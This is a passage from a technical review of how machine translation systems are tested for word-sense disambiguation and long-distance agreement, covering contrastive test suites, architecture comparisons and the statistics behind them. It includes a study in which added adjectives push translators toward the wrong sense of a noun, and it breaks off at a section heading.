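Before the extra training, the same German model was wrong in 12% of cases on one set and 76% on the other. This is probably because Martelli and colleagues took one example per sense from dictionaries and deliberately chose words with many senses, which greatly over-represents unusual meanings. Their choice made sense in 2022, when Campolungo and colleagues described ContraWSD as outdated because newer systems scored very high on it. But a DiBiMT accuracy of 30% doesn't mean that a system mistranslates 70% of ambiguous words in ordinary text.

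Martelli and colleagues also ran ESCHER, a program trained only to pick the right dictionary sense of an English word, on the English sentences. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 81% on the usual tests for such programs, which suggests that these sentences are harder. DeepL did slightly better than ESCHER when translating into German and Russian, and every other system did far worse in every language.

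Because all five languages share the same English sentences, the benchmark also shows whether a multilingual system chooses the same sense of a word for each one. On average, the systems chose the same sense for two different target languages about 70% of the time. If the encoder, which reads the English sentence, determined the sense alone, the figure should be close to 100%. Gaps in BabelNet lower the figure somewhat, especially for Chinese, but the decoder probably also influences the choice.

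### Using a second translation model as the judge

A word list can't include every good translation. Contrastive conditioning, which Vamvas and Sennrich proposed in 2021, needs no list because a second translation model evaluates the output.

Suppose that a system has translated *Drain the pasta and return the pasta to the pot*. The tester writes two versions of the English sentence with a clue to the meaning, one with *cooking pot* and one with *flower pot*. An evaluator model then computes how probable the system's translation is as a translation of each version. If $Y$ is the translation, $X^{+}$ the source with the right clue and $X^{-}$ the source with the wrong one, the translation counts as correct when

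$$\text{score}(Y \mid X^{+}) > \text{score}(Y \mid X^{-}).$$

Whereas ContraWSD compares two translations of one source, contrastive conditioning scores one translation against two sources. Both scores are for the same sequence of tokens, so differences in length cannot distort the comparison as they can in ordinary scoring. The method needs only the evaluator's probabilities, so the tested system can be an online service. Synonyms, compounds and inflected forms need no special treatment as long as the evaluator handles them correctly.

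The verdicts depend on the evaluator's accuracy. If a word sense was rare in its training data, it may misjudge a correct translation of that sense. If the system left out the ambiguous word, the two scores will be nearly equal, and small differences elsewhere in the sentence will determine the verdict.

A recent use of the method shows how a weak signal can affect the results. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested whether small models become less biased if they learn from several translations of each sentence by a larger model instead of one. The test sentences came from WinoMT, an English set in which a pronoun reveals the gender of a person identified by occupation. The evaluator was NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model from Meta, and the target languages were Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. The paper reports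 less gender bias in the models that learned from several translations.

All seven of its English–Swahili accuracies, however, lie between 49.2% and 52.9%, and choosing at random between a male and a female clue would give 50%. Swahili, Igbo and Bambara each use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so most correct translations of these sentences do not indicate gender, and an evaluator has no basis for choosing a clue. The differences between the models are therefore weak evidence of a change in bias.

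### Language models on the same sentences

*Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Iyer, Chen and Birch, July 2023) compared large language models with translation systems on DiBiMT. The language models in the table received five translated example sentences before each test sentence.

| System | Spanish | Italian | Chinese | Russian | German | Average |
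|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 63.9% | 65.5% | 58.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 66.4% |
| NLLB-200 (largest) | 61.3% | 67.2% | 48.0% | 67.9% | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 60.8% | 63.5% | 42.5% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 59.2% |
| Google Translate | 54.7% | 53.6% | 52.1% | 62.0% | 67.4% | 58.0% |
| BLOOMZ 176B | 68.6% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 52.6% | 44.9% | 55.7% |

BLOOMZ beat DeepL in Spanish and Chinese, the two target languages that its developers deliberately included in its training text, but was far behind in the other three. LLaMA was similarly weak in Chinese, which its developers did not include. The averages therefore partly reflect which languages each model was trained on, so the results within a single language are more informative.

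Google Translate's average rose from 20% to 58% between the two studies. Part of the increase may come from a difference in access. Martelli and colleagues used the translation function in Google Sheets, while Iyer and colleagues used the programming interface, and the two may not have run the same model at the time.

Iyer and colleagues then ran ESCHER on each test sentence to find the sense of its most ambiguous word, and gave the language models example translations that contained the same sense. With five such examples, BLOOMZ rose from 68.6% to 71.3% in Spanish and LLaMA 65B from 60.8% to 63.7%. Further training on sentences with rare senses and highly ambiguous words helped a small model much more. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, improved from 49.8% to 63.3% in Spanish.

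DiBiMT accuracy also correlated with overall translation quality on another test set, at 0.83 for a variant of BLEU and 0.76 for COMET, a neural metric. Some of this correlation is trivial, because the comparison included models translating into languages they had barely learned, which lowers all the scores together.

All of these language models are now several generations old, so the table is a record of 2023 and says little about current systems.

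### When the right sense depends on the subject area

In *DMDTEval*, Man, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on words whose translation changes with the subject area. English *power*, for example, usually becomes one Chinese word in a physics text and another in a political one. They aligned the words of English and Chinese training texts from five areas (education, law, news, science and spoken language) and listed every English word whose translation differed between areas. They then corrected the alignments by hand and marked these words in the test sentences. Accuracy is the share of all marked words that the model translates correctly, so no output is excluded.

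They used Qwen2.5-7B, the best of five small open models in a preliminary comparison, and varied the prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Change from adding information about the subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to translate | 41.5% | – |
| Plain request that names the subject area | 44.6% | +3.1 |
| Step-by-step request | 45.6% | – |
| Step-by-step request that names the subject area | 46.5% | +0.9 |
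| Step-by-step request to work out the subject area first | 36.7% | −8.9 |

Telling this model the subject area helps a little, but asking it to identify the subject area does considerable harm. The harm barely shows in the overall metrics. In the last row, BLEU was only 0.8 points lower than with the ordinary step-by-step request, and COMET was 0.2 higher.

The low absolute figures are harder to interpret, because a word gets on the list when its translations differ between areas, and those translations may be synonyms rather than different senses. Man and colleagues do not report human accuracy on the marked words, so it is unclear how far 46% is below a careful translator's score. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

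### Sentences with more than one right translation

Every suite so far treats one sense as correct. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied Chinese sentences with two valid readings and asked whether a model's translations reflect both. The ambiguity is in the grammar, not in a single word. For example, 保护主人的猫 can mean "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner".

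A single translation can't answer the question, since the system has to pick one reading. Mo and colleagues therefore had each model translate every sentence 50 times, with random variation. A smaller model, trained on 200,000 pairs of translations that GPT-4.1 had judged, decided which translations meant the same, and a program grouped them accordingly. If the groups contain the shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the translations, the semantic entropy is

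$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i.$$

It is 0 when all 50 translations mean the same and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when they split evenly between two meanings.

Mo and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. For the sentence about the cat, the base version of Qwen3-8B wrote "protect the owner's cat" in 46% of its translations and "the cat that protects its owner" in 36%. The instruction-tuned version gave the second reading all 50 times, while the instruction-tuned version of the larger Qwen3-14B gave the first reading just as consistently. A suite that checked one translation from each instruction-tuned model would find two contradictory translations, both correct.

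Every model varied its translations more for ambiguous sentences than for similar unambiguous ones. On Mo and colleagues' new test set, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had an entropy of 1.61 for ambiguous sentences and 1.31 for unambiguous ones. After instruction tuning, the figures were 0.44 and 0.38. Mo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models overconfident and narrows the gap between the two kinds of sentence.

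The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The gap narrows in absolute terms, but the base models' variety includes a lot of noise. An entropy of 1.31 on sentences with only one meaning corresponds to nearly four equally common meanings. In relative terms, ambiguity raised entropy by 19% to 24% in the base models and by 16% to 39% in the instruction-tuned ones. By this measure, most of the tuned models respond to ambiguity at least as strongly as the base models, although they usually settle on a single reading.

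## Comparing network architectures on the same tests

Attention links any two words in a sentence directly, so many researchers expected the Transformer to handle distant words better than a recurrent network. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer systems on the same text and used each one to score the same items from LingEval97 and ContraWSD.

### Shorter paths between words

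Information travels from one word to another through a chain of computations, and each one can lose part of it. The number of computations in the chain is the path length. For two tokens $n$ positions apart, the path lengths are

$$\text{RNN: } n, \qquad \text{CNN: } \left\lceil \frac{n}{k-1} \right\rceil, \qquad \text{Transformer: } 1,$$

where $k$, the kernel size, is the number of neighbouring tokens that one convolution covers. If a subject stands 12 tokens before its verb, an RNN needs 12 steps. A CNN needs 6 with kernel size 3 and 2 with kernel size 7, and a Transformer needs one.

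"Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning" (2017) and "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, both argued that shorter paths between words make a dependency easier to learn, but compared systems mainly by BLEU, which can't show which ability has improved. Tang and colleagues suspected that the newer designs might instead be better at extracting meaning from the source sentence, so they tested word senses as well as agreement.

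The formula omits the limited reach of a CNN. With $L$ layers, the decoder can look back over $L(k-1)$ tokens, which is 16 for 8 layers with kernel size 3. No path within the German sentence connects tokens farther apart than that. LingEval97 counts distance in words, and German words often split into several tokens, so 16 tokens can cover far fewer than 16 words.

The formula also covers only connections within the encoder or the decoder. All three kinds of system have attention from the decoder to the encoder, so any of them can reach the English subject in one step. Short paths should therefore matter less in translation than in a plain language model.

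### How Tang and colleagues matched the systems

They used one toolkit, Sockeye, and about 5.9 million English–German sentence pairs from WMT 2017. Every network had 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, with the same vocabulary, the same optimiser and mostly the same training techniques. A few settings depended on the design, such as the CNN's kernel size of 3 and the Transformer's eight attention heads, which are separate attention computations that can each focus on different words.

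Identical settings can still favour one architecture, so Tang and colleagues checked that their systems did about as well as the best published Sockeye results. They also trained a deeper RNN with another toolkit, Marian, to see whether the findings held for a stronger recurrent system.

### Agreement beyond ten words

The table gives BLEU on the 2017 news test and accuracy on the agreement pairs whose subject and verb are more than 10 words apart.

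| System | BLEU | Agreement beyond 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 25.1 | 95.1% |
| Deeper RNN | 26.1 | 96.3% |
| CNN | 25.2 | 84.9% |
| Transformer | 27.5 | 97.1% |

The Transformer has the highest average accuracy, and the plain RNN makes about 1.7 times as many errors. The Transformer beat the deeper RNN at distances of 11 and 12 words, but the deeper RNN did as well or better from 13 words onwards. This suggests that path length is not the reason for the Transformer's advantage, which would otherwise grow with distance.

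The crossover may be chance. LingEval97 has so few pairs at each long distance that an accuracy of 96% there has a margin of about 2.5 points. Even so, the results show no sign of an advantage that grows with distance.

The CNN has much shorter paths than the RNN and about the same BLEU score, yet it makes three times as many errors. Tang and colleagues varied the number of layers and the kernel size to find out whether the CNN's limited reach caused the extra errors. They later added a 15-layer network trained by the developers of the convolutional system.

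| Layers | Kernel size | Reach in tokens | BLEU (2014 test) | Agreement beyond 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 22.9 | 81.1% |
| 6 | 3 | 12 | 23.6 | 82.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 16 | 23.9 | 84.9% |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 23.5 | 89.7% |
| 8 | 7 | 48 | 23.3 | 91.3% |
| 15 | 3 | 30 | 25.2 | 92.7% |

The CNN's accuracy rose with its reach, but even with a reach of 48 tokens it was almost 4 points behind the RNN. It also did worse than the RNN at distances within its reach. Tang and colleagues suggest that convolutions are poor at recognising the same relation at varying distances, though they did not test this.

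The last row also counts against the path-length argument. The 15-layer network needs 6 convolutions to cross 12 tokens and the network with kernel size 7 needs 2, but the 15-layer network is more accurate. The two networks come from different toolkits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A developer who tuned the 8-layer CNN for BLEU would choose kernel size 3 and give up more than 6 points of long-distance agreement.

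### Why an earlier study favoured recurrent networks

Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, had reached the opposite conclusion about Transformers. They trained an LSTM and a Transformer as language models on the English agreement corpus of Linzen and colleagues. The LSTM chose the right verb form more often, and its lead grew as the subject and verb got farther apart and as the number of attractors rose. Tran and colleagues suggested that an LSTM learns sentence structure better because it has to compress everything it has read into a single vector.

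The earlier study used only 10% of the corpus for training, and its search for the best settings covered Transformers with two or four attention heads. Tang and colleagues therefore retrained their systems on about 135,000 sentence pairs. They then adopted similar settings, with 4 layers and 128-dimensional vectors, and varied the number of heads.

| Training data and settings | RNN | Transformer |
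|---|---|---|
| 5.9 million pairs, original settings, 8 heads | 95.1% | 97.1% |
| 135,000 pairs, original settings, 8 heads | 77.3% | 74.6% |
| 135,000 pairs, small networks, 2 heads | 77.7% | 71.9% |
| 135,000 pairs, small networks, 4 heads | 77.7% | 73.8% |
| 135,000 pairs, small networks, 8 heads | 77.7% | 75.3% |

Tang and colleagues concluded that the Transformer did poorly in the earlier study because of its settings, particularly the small number of attention heads. They argue that with few heads, nearby words can outweigh a distant subject. The number of heads had little effect on BLEU.

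But the number of heads explains only part of the gap, since going from two heads to eight recovers 3.4 of the 5.8 points by which the small Transformer trails the RNN. Tang and colleagues also describe the two systems in the second row as similar, although they differ by 2.7 points, almost as much as the extra heads add. All the systems trained on 135,000 pairs score 12 BLEU or less, so they hardly translate at all. A simpler explanation, that Transformers need more training data than RNNs to learn agreement, fits the runs about as well.

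The two studies also differ in task and language, because Tran and colleagues tested English language models, which have no source sentence to consult.

*What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) cites the study of Tran and colleagues as evidence that better average word prediction does not guarantee better agreement. It reports that the Transformer predicted the average word better than the LSTM but made three times as many agreement errors when there were four attractors. However, the published paper by Tran and colleagues gives a perplexity of 67.06 for the LSTM and 69.14 for the Transformer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so by these figures the LSTM was better at both word prediction and agreement. Only 0.25% of the dependencies in the corpus have three or more attractors, so cases with four are very rare.

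### Word senses, before and after a closer match

Tang and colleagues tested the same architectures on ContraWSD. They also tested a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an RNN decoder, because others had found that this combination could beat a pure Transformer on BLEU.

After publication, they repeated the experiments with more similar networks. The original systems had differed in more than their use of recurrence, convolution or self-attention (attention among the words of one sentence). A Transformer also has several layers of attention from the decoder to the encoder, each with multiple heads, and feed-forward layers that process each position separately. For the rerun, they gave these parts to the RNN and the CNN and trained every system with six encoder and six decoder layers.

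| System | German–English, original | German–English, rerun | German–French, original | German–French, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 84.0% | 88.1% | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| CNN | 82.3% | 87.2% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Transformer | 90.3% | 89.1% | 76.7% | 76.8% |
| Hybrid | 86.1% | 87.8% | 74.2% | 76.5% |

In the original experiment, the Transformer led the RNN by 6.3 points in English and 4.5 in French. Tang and colleagues concluded that Transformers are strong at extracting meaning. In the rerun, the lead shrank to 1.0 and 0.9 points, so most of the original advantage came from parts that an RNN can also have.

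The Transformer's English lead shrank by 5.3 points. Of these, 4.1 came from the RNN's improvement and 1.2 from the Transformer doing worse with its new settings. The change of settings thus raised the RNN's score by more than the Transformer's remaining lead.

The hybrid originally scored between the RNN and the Transformer, which suggested that both the encoder and the decoder influence the choice of sense. In the rerun, it scored slightly below the RNN in English and close to the Transformer in French, so the new results don't clearly support that conclusion.

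In the rerun, the RNN scored 96.9% on agreement beyond 10 words, the Transformer 96.6% and the CNN 85.0%. The CNN's BLEU score on the 2014 test rose from 23.9 to 25.4, close to the RNN's 25.6, but its agreement accuracy barely changed.

Self-attention can still be credited with a lead of about one point on word senses and about one BLEU point on the German–English news tests. It has no measurable advantage over recurrence on distant agreement. Both designs, which can reach back over the whole sentence, have a large advantage over convolution there. Self-attention also has a practical advantage that these suites don't measure. Its computations can run in parallel, whereas an RNN has to process a sentence step by step.

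### What a lead of one point shows

Tang and colleagues report a single result for each configuration. Training starts from random values and processes the data in random order, so training the same design again would give a somewhat different accuracy.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an idea of how much training runs can differ. It covers LSTM, Transformer and Mamba networks (Mamba is a newer recurrent design) that learn artificial languages, with four runs per network. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 point on one test, but on another task only two of four runs succeeded.

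*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a small Transformer that learned subject-verb agreement from template sentences, again in four runs, which produced two different solutions. In three of them, cutting the direct attention link between subject and verb in one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, it did not, because some of the information also passed through the other layer.

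If runs of the systems in *Why Self-Attention?* also had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A lead would then have to exceed about 2.8 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The original lead of 6.3 points on word senses is above this threshold, but the rerun's lead of 1.0 is not. Confirming a true lead of 1 point would take at least eight runs of each design. Large translation systems may vary less between runs, but one run of each isn't enough to tell.

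The choice of test items is another source of chance. The remaining lead of 1.0 points corresponds to about 72 of the 7,243 German–English items, which is fewer than the average sense has. This difference would probably be significant if the items were independent, but they belong to only 84 senses. With the correction for grouped items, and a correlation of 0.1 as before, the lead would be significant only if the two systems gave different results on fewer than about 140 items, or 2% of the total. Both systems fail on more than 10% of the items, so they almost certainly differ on more than 140. The original lead of about 450 items would remain significant with this correction.

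*Learning from Context* shows how to calculate error bars for such data. Its agreement test reuses the same nouns in many sentences, so the paper resamples whole groups of related sentences at random 1,000 times to measure how much the accuracy varies. For ContraWSD, the items should be grouped by noun rather than by sense, because results for the senses of a noun are not independent. A system that favours *snake* more strongly gets more items right for one sense of *Schlange* and fewer for the other.

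Some evidence favours the Transformer. It came first on word senses in both language pairs, before and after the rerun, and had the best BLEU and perplexity each time. Such consistency would be unlikely if the architectures were equally good, although the two language pairs are not fully independent tests, because they share a source language and were built the same way. The evidence supports a small advantage for the Transformer, but the exact size is less certain.

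### Training data matters more than the design

The amount of training data affected accuracy far more than the choice between an RNN and a Transformer. When Tang and colleagues cut their data from 5.9 million pairs to 135,000, the Transformer's accuracy on long-distance agreement fell from 97.1% to 74.6%. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's Transformer, which was much larger and trained on far more text, reached 97.0% on ContraWSD's German–English word-sense items, compared with 89.1% in the rerun.

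The kind of data matters too. Edinburgh's 2017 system combined four deep RNNs and was trained on 10 million additional sentence pairs in which one side was machine-translated. It scored 1.4 BLEU points higher on news than the original Transformer of Tang and colleagues, but its 87.9% accuracy on ContraWSD was 2.4 points lower. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the additional pairs, which came from news and so helped more on the news test than on ContraWSD, whose sources are mixed.

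An accuracy gap between two systems trained on different data can't be attributed to their architecture. The 2020 version of MuCoW avoids this problem by including training sets, so every system can learn from the same known mix of senses. *Democratizing Neural Machine Translation with OPUS-MT* (2022) reports that how a system split words into fragments had little effect on which senses it chose, and that accuracy fell in every language on sentences from noisy sources.

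### Replacing learned attention with fixed patterns

Another way to study self-attention is to change only that part of a Transformer. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the learned self-attention in the encoder and decoder with a fixed bell curve centred on the current token or one of its neighbours, so the weights depend on the tokens' positions and not on the words. BLEU fell only from 26.8 to 26.3 on the 2014 English–German test. When they also fixed the attention from the decoder to the encoder, BLEU fell to 21.7.

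They then scored LingEval97 with all three versions.

| LingEval97 category | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 87.5% | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Noun-phrase agreement | 54.2% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Error adds a negation (*ein* → *kein*) | 94.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Error removes a negation (*kein* → *ein*) | 91.4% | 88.3% | 79.9% |

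The gap on subject-verb agreement widened with distance for both fixed versions, but the BLEU difference between the learned system and the one with fixed self-attention stayed about the same for short and long sentences. The test suite therefore revealed a weakness with distant words that did not show up in BLEU. Agreement suffered most when the decoder's attention to the English words was fixed, which is consistent with the idea that a translation system determines the verb's number partly from the source.

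The absolute figures may be unreliable. Even the fully learned Transformer solved only 54.2% of the noun-phrase pairs, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing, whereas Sennrich's best system had solved 98.7%. A system that translates reasonably well should know the gender of common German nouns, so something may have gone wrong when You and colleagues prepared or scored these sentences. Any such fault could also affect the other categories.

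You et al. were surprised that the fixed versions were better at rejecting an added *kein* and left the explanation open. The two negation rows together suggest that the system with all attention fixed is biased toward *ein*, which is right when the error adds a negation and wrong when it removes one. Its accuracy averaged over the two rows is 89.3%, compared with 93.1% for the learned system, so its higher score on added negations alone doesn't show that it handles negation better.

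*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* tested a milder change, fixing seven of the eight attention heads in each encoder layer and leaving the decoder unchanged. The fixed heads always look at the same positions, such as the previous word or the start of the sentence. Long-distance agreement remained accurate, as described earlier, and the study also tested word senses in German-to-English translation.

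| Encoder attention | ContraWSD, 1 decoder layer | ContraWSD, 6 decoder layers | MuCoW, 1 decoder layer | MuCoW, 6 decoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned heads | 80.4% | 83.1% | 74.1% | 76.1% |
| 7 fixed heads, 1 learned | 79.3% | 83.4% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| 7 fixed heads, learned head switched off | 76.1% | 81.6% | 72.1% | 75.7% |

With six decoder layers, the system with fixed heads does at least as well as the ordinary one, but with a single decoder layer, it does slightly worse. A stronger decoder therefore seems to compensate for a simpler encoder.

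The researchers conclude from the last row that the learned head plays a key role in choosing senses. But they switched it off only after training, when the rest of the network had learned to rely on it. They also trained a system with all eight heads fixed, and its BLEU score was within half a point of the ordinary system's. They didn't test the fixed-head system on the word-sense suites, which would have shown whether a network needs a learned head to choose senses or only uses one when it has it.

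### Adding phrases to a Transformer

The opposite approach is to give a Transformer extra help with relating distant words. In *Learning Source Phrase Representations for Neural Machine Translation*, the network cuts the source sentence into phrases of three to eight tokens and computes one vector for each phrase. It attends to the phrases first, then to the single tokens. There are fewer phrases than tokens, so distant parts of the sentence are closer together when counted in phrases.

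Besides improving distant agreement, the phrases raised BLEU by 1.72 points on sentences with more than 45 tokens and by 0.93 on those with fewer than 15. However, the parts added to handle phrases almost doubled the number of parameters, from 88 million to 173 million, and the experiments had no control system of the same size without phrases. The nearest comparison is a large standard Transformer with 264 million parameters, which got a slightly lower BLEU score than the smaller network with phrases.

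The large Transformer is also relevant to the attention-head explanation, because it has 16 heads instead of 8. If more heads mainly helped with distant words, it should have gained most on long sentences, but it gained about as much on short ones (1.14 BLEU points) as on long ones (1.20). The number of heads may matter mainly when it is very low, as in the small networks with two.

### State-space models and other newer designs

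Since 2023, recurrent designs have returned as state-space models such as Mamba, which read a text step by step and keep a running summary of fixed size, like an RNN. Their update rule is linear in the summary, which allows fast parallel training, and Mamba adjusts the rule to each input token so that it can selectively keep or discard information. The path between two tokens is again as long as the distance between them, so the 2018 question of whether path length affects long-distance agreement applies to these models too.

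*How Effective are State Space Models for Machine Translation?* (Pitorro, Vasylenko and colleagues, 2024) compares state space models with Transformers of about the same size, 77 to 79 million parameters. The table gives English–German COMET scores. For the last column, half of the training examples were single sentences, and the other half were each made of ten random sentences joined together.

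| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Paragraphs, after training on joined sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 77.1 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Transformer, decoder only | 77.9 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| Mamba | 77.8 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
| Mamba with two attention layers | 79.9 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| RetNet | 71.7 | – | – |

Mamba matched the Transformers on single sentences but fell slightly behind on paragraphs. Pitorro and colleagues expected the gap on paragraphs because Mamba's summary of the preceding text has a limited capacity. Adding just two attention layers put it ahead on single sentences. Mamba also copied names it had never seen in training about as reliably as the Transformers did.

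RetNet, another recurrent design, did worst. Its summary gives less and less weight to older tokens, and Pitorro and colleagues suspect that this focus on nearby words hurts translation. This suspected weakness resembles the CNN's, so LingEval97's long-distance examples would be an obvious test for RetNet.

Pitorro and colleagues, however, did not use a contrastive test suite. Their scores can't show whether Mamba handles agreement as well as a Transformer, because models with similar scores can differ on agreement. The 2018 CNN matched the RNN on BLEU but was about 10 points worse on distant agreement.

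Results from language models suggest that agreement should be easy for the new designs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that linear layers, the kind that state-space models use, do well with very short contexts, but that attention is needed to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back. LingEval97's sentences are far shorter than a few hundred tokens. In models that combine both kinds of layer, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that linear layers help determine what to look for and ordinary attention retrieves it.

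*TF3-RO-50M* (2026) compared a Transformer and a Mamba model with about 50 million parameters each, both trained on stories in Romanian, a language with many word endings. The Transformer predicted words slightly better, and both models scored high on a rule-based grammar checker. But a grammar checker rates only the sentences a model writes, which may leave out constructions it handles badly. A contrastive suite would test the model on those constructions.

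Comparisons with older designs have become harder because almost all recent large models are Transformers or hybrids. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), a study of agreement errors, left out LSTMs because comparing them with recent large Transformers might not be meaningful. The two kinds of model differ in size and training data as well as in design. The study also treated the test sentences and the models as random effects, much as psychologists treat the participants in an experiment, so that its conclusions don't depend on one model or a few odd sentences.

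A Transformer's failure can also depend on how the test presents the task. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses agreement in nested sentences, where one clause sits inside another. Transformers had been nearly perfect on short nested sentences but worse than chance on long ones. When a researcher later added eight example sentences to the prompt, both models tested improved significantly. Examples in a prompt don't change the network itself, so the low scores were not a fixed limit of the architecture.

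## What a correct choice rests on

Two systems can solve the same ContraWSD item for different reasons. One may translate *Schlange* as *line* because the sentence describes people waiting, the other because some word in the sentence often appeared near *line* in its training data. To try to tell such cases apart, some researchers change the input slightly and check whether the choice changes when it shouldn't. Others examine the vectors and attention weights inside the network, and sometimes alter them.

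### Words that pull towards a sense

Google Translate once rendered *John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988* with *Quelle*, the German word for a spring of water. Without *hot*, it correctly used *Frühling*, the season. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, suspected that *hot* caused the error because it mostly occurs with the water sense in training data. They call such a context word an attractor. These sense attractors differ from the agreement attractors of Linzen and colleagues, which are nouns with the wrong number.

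Emelin and colleagues studied English nouns with several unrelated meanings that German expresses with different nouns. They took the translations of each sense from BabelNet and corrected the lists by hand. They then counted context words in two English–German training sets, one of film subtitles and one from WMT's 2019 news task.

They measured the pull of a context word $w$ towards a sense $s$ in two ways. FREQ is the number of training sentences in which $w$ occurs together with the noun in sense $s$. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) compares this number with what chance would produce:

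$$\text{PPMI}(w, s) = \max\left(\log \frac{P(w, s)}{P(w)\,P(s)},\ 0\right)$$

The paper prints the formula without the logarithm. The usual form is probably intended, because a ratio of probabilities is never negative, so the maximum would have no effect without the logarithm.

Suppose the training data has 1,000 sentences containing *spring*, and the word means the season in 700 of them, a water source in 200 and a metal device in 100.

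| Context word | With season | With water source | With device | PPMI, season | PPMI, water source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 8 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 1988 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| come | 75 | 20 | 5 | 0.07 | 0 |

*Hot* occurs in 50 of the 1,000 sentences, and a fifth of all sentences have the water sense, so we would expect them to occur together 10 times by chance. They occur together 40 times, four times as often, which gives a PPMI of ln 4, or 1.39. *Come* has the highest count in the table, but its 75 sentences with the season sense are barely more than the 70 expected by chance. FREQ therefore depends on both how strongly a word is associated with a sense and how common that sense is, while PPMI largely removes the effect of the sense's frequency.

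A sentence's score for a sense is the average of its words' scores. If only *hot* and *1988* have counts in the ten-word example, the FREQ score is 4.0 for the water source and 1.4 for the season, a pull of 2.6 towards the wrong sense. Without *hot*, the scores over the remaining nine words are 0 and 0.7, so the sentence leans towards the season.

### Predicting errors from the training data

Emelin and colleagues trained a Transformer, an LSTM and a CNN on each of the two data sets and had them translate new sentences. The best predictor of a wrong sense was the highest FREQ score of any wrong sense minus the FREQ score of the correct one. The rank-biserial correlation between this difference and errors was between 0.69 and 0.73 for all six systems. A correlation of 0.7 means that when every mistranslated sentence is compared with every correctly translated one, the mistranslated sentence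 has the larger difference in about 85% of the pairs. Sentence length did not predict errors.

The models chose the right sense in up to 96% of randomly drawn sentences. In the 3,000 sentences from each data set with the strongest pull toward the wrong sense, even the best model, the Transformer, chose correctly only 77% to 82% of the time. Error rates on these sentences were up to 6.1 times as high as on the random ones.

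Much of this could be due to models' known weakness on rare senses. A sense with few training sentences has low counts for every context word, so the difference in FREQ almost automatically favours more common senses. When Emelin and colleagues instead collected 3,000 sentences with the rarest senses, 73% of them in the subtitles and 64% in the news were the same sentences as before. The correlation therefore doesn't show by itself that particular words mislead a model. To show that, one has to change a word while keeping the sense the same.

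### One added adjective

Emelin and colleagues did this by adding or replacing one adjective in a sentence. They wanted changes that would not trouble a human reader, so they used only adjectives that described the noun in its correct sense somewhere in the training data. For a baseball *bat*, this permits *huge* but should exclude *flying*. The original sentence also had to make the sense clear enough for a German language model to guess it when the noun's translation was blanked out. Finally, they discarded altered sentences that another language model rated as much less natural than the originals.

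An attempt counted as successful only if the system first translated the noun correctly and then switched to the sense that the adjective favours. The three examples below succeeded against the Transformer trained on subtitles.

| English, with the added adjective in brackets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| opens the (large) boot | *Kofferraum* (of a car) | *Stiefel* (footwear) |
| worked out all the (nasty) bugs | *Fehler* (errors) | *Käfer* (beetles) |
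| newspapers and (different) letters | *Briefen* (mail) | *Buchstaben* (characters) |

Emelin and colleagues assembled 10,000 altered sentences per data set, choosing the adjectives most strongly associated with the wrong sense of the ambiguous noun in the training data. Between 4.6% and 24.4% of these sentences made the system choose the wrong sense, depending on the system and the data. This is up to 4.25 times the rate for sentences drawn at random from the same pool, so the training counts predict which adjectives are likely to cause errors. Changes next to the ambiguous noun caused errors more often than changes elsewhere in the sentence.

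Two bilingual judges also worked out the sense in 1,000 of the altered sentences and chose wrongly in 11.2% of them. Emelin and colleagues compared this with 11.5% for 1,000 natural sentences and concluded that the altered ones are no more ambiguous. But the natural sentences came from the sets with a strong pull toward the wrong sense, and were not the altered sentences with the adjective removed. Nor did the judges look specifically at the sentences that fooled a system. The adjective may therefore have made some of those sentences unclear to people too. The judges also rated the altered sentences as slightly less natural, at 3.94 against 4.18 out of 5, though their ratings agreed poorly.

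The adjectives that cause errors in one system mostly don't cause them in another. This was true even of two Transformers that differed only in the random values at the start of training. Of the sentences where an adjective caused an error in at least one of the two models, only 25% for subtitles and 12% for news had an error in both. The models had learned from identical counts, so the counts can't explain why only one of them mistranslates a given sentence. The counts make an error more likely, and chance in training seems to decide much of the rest.

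### Finding the noun behind *it*

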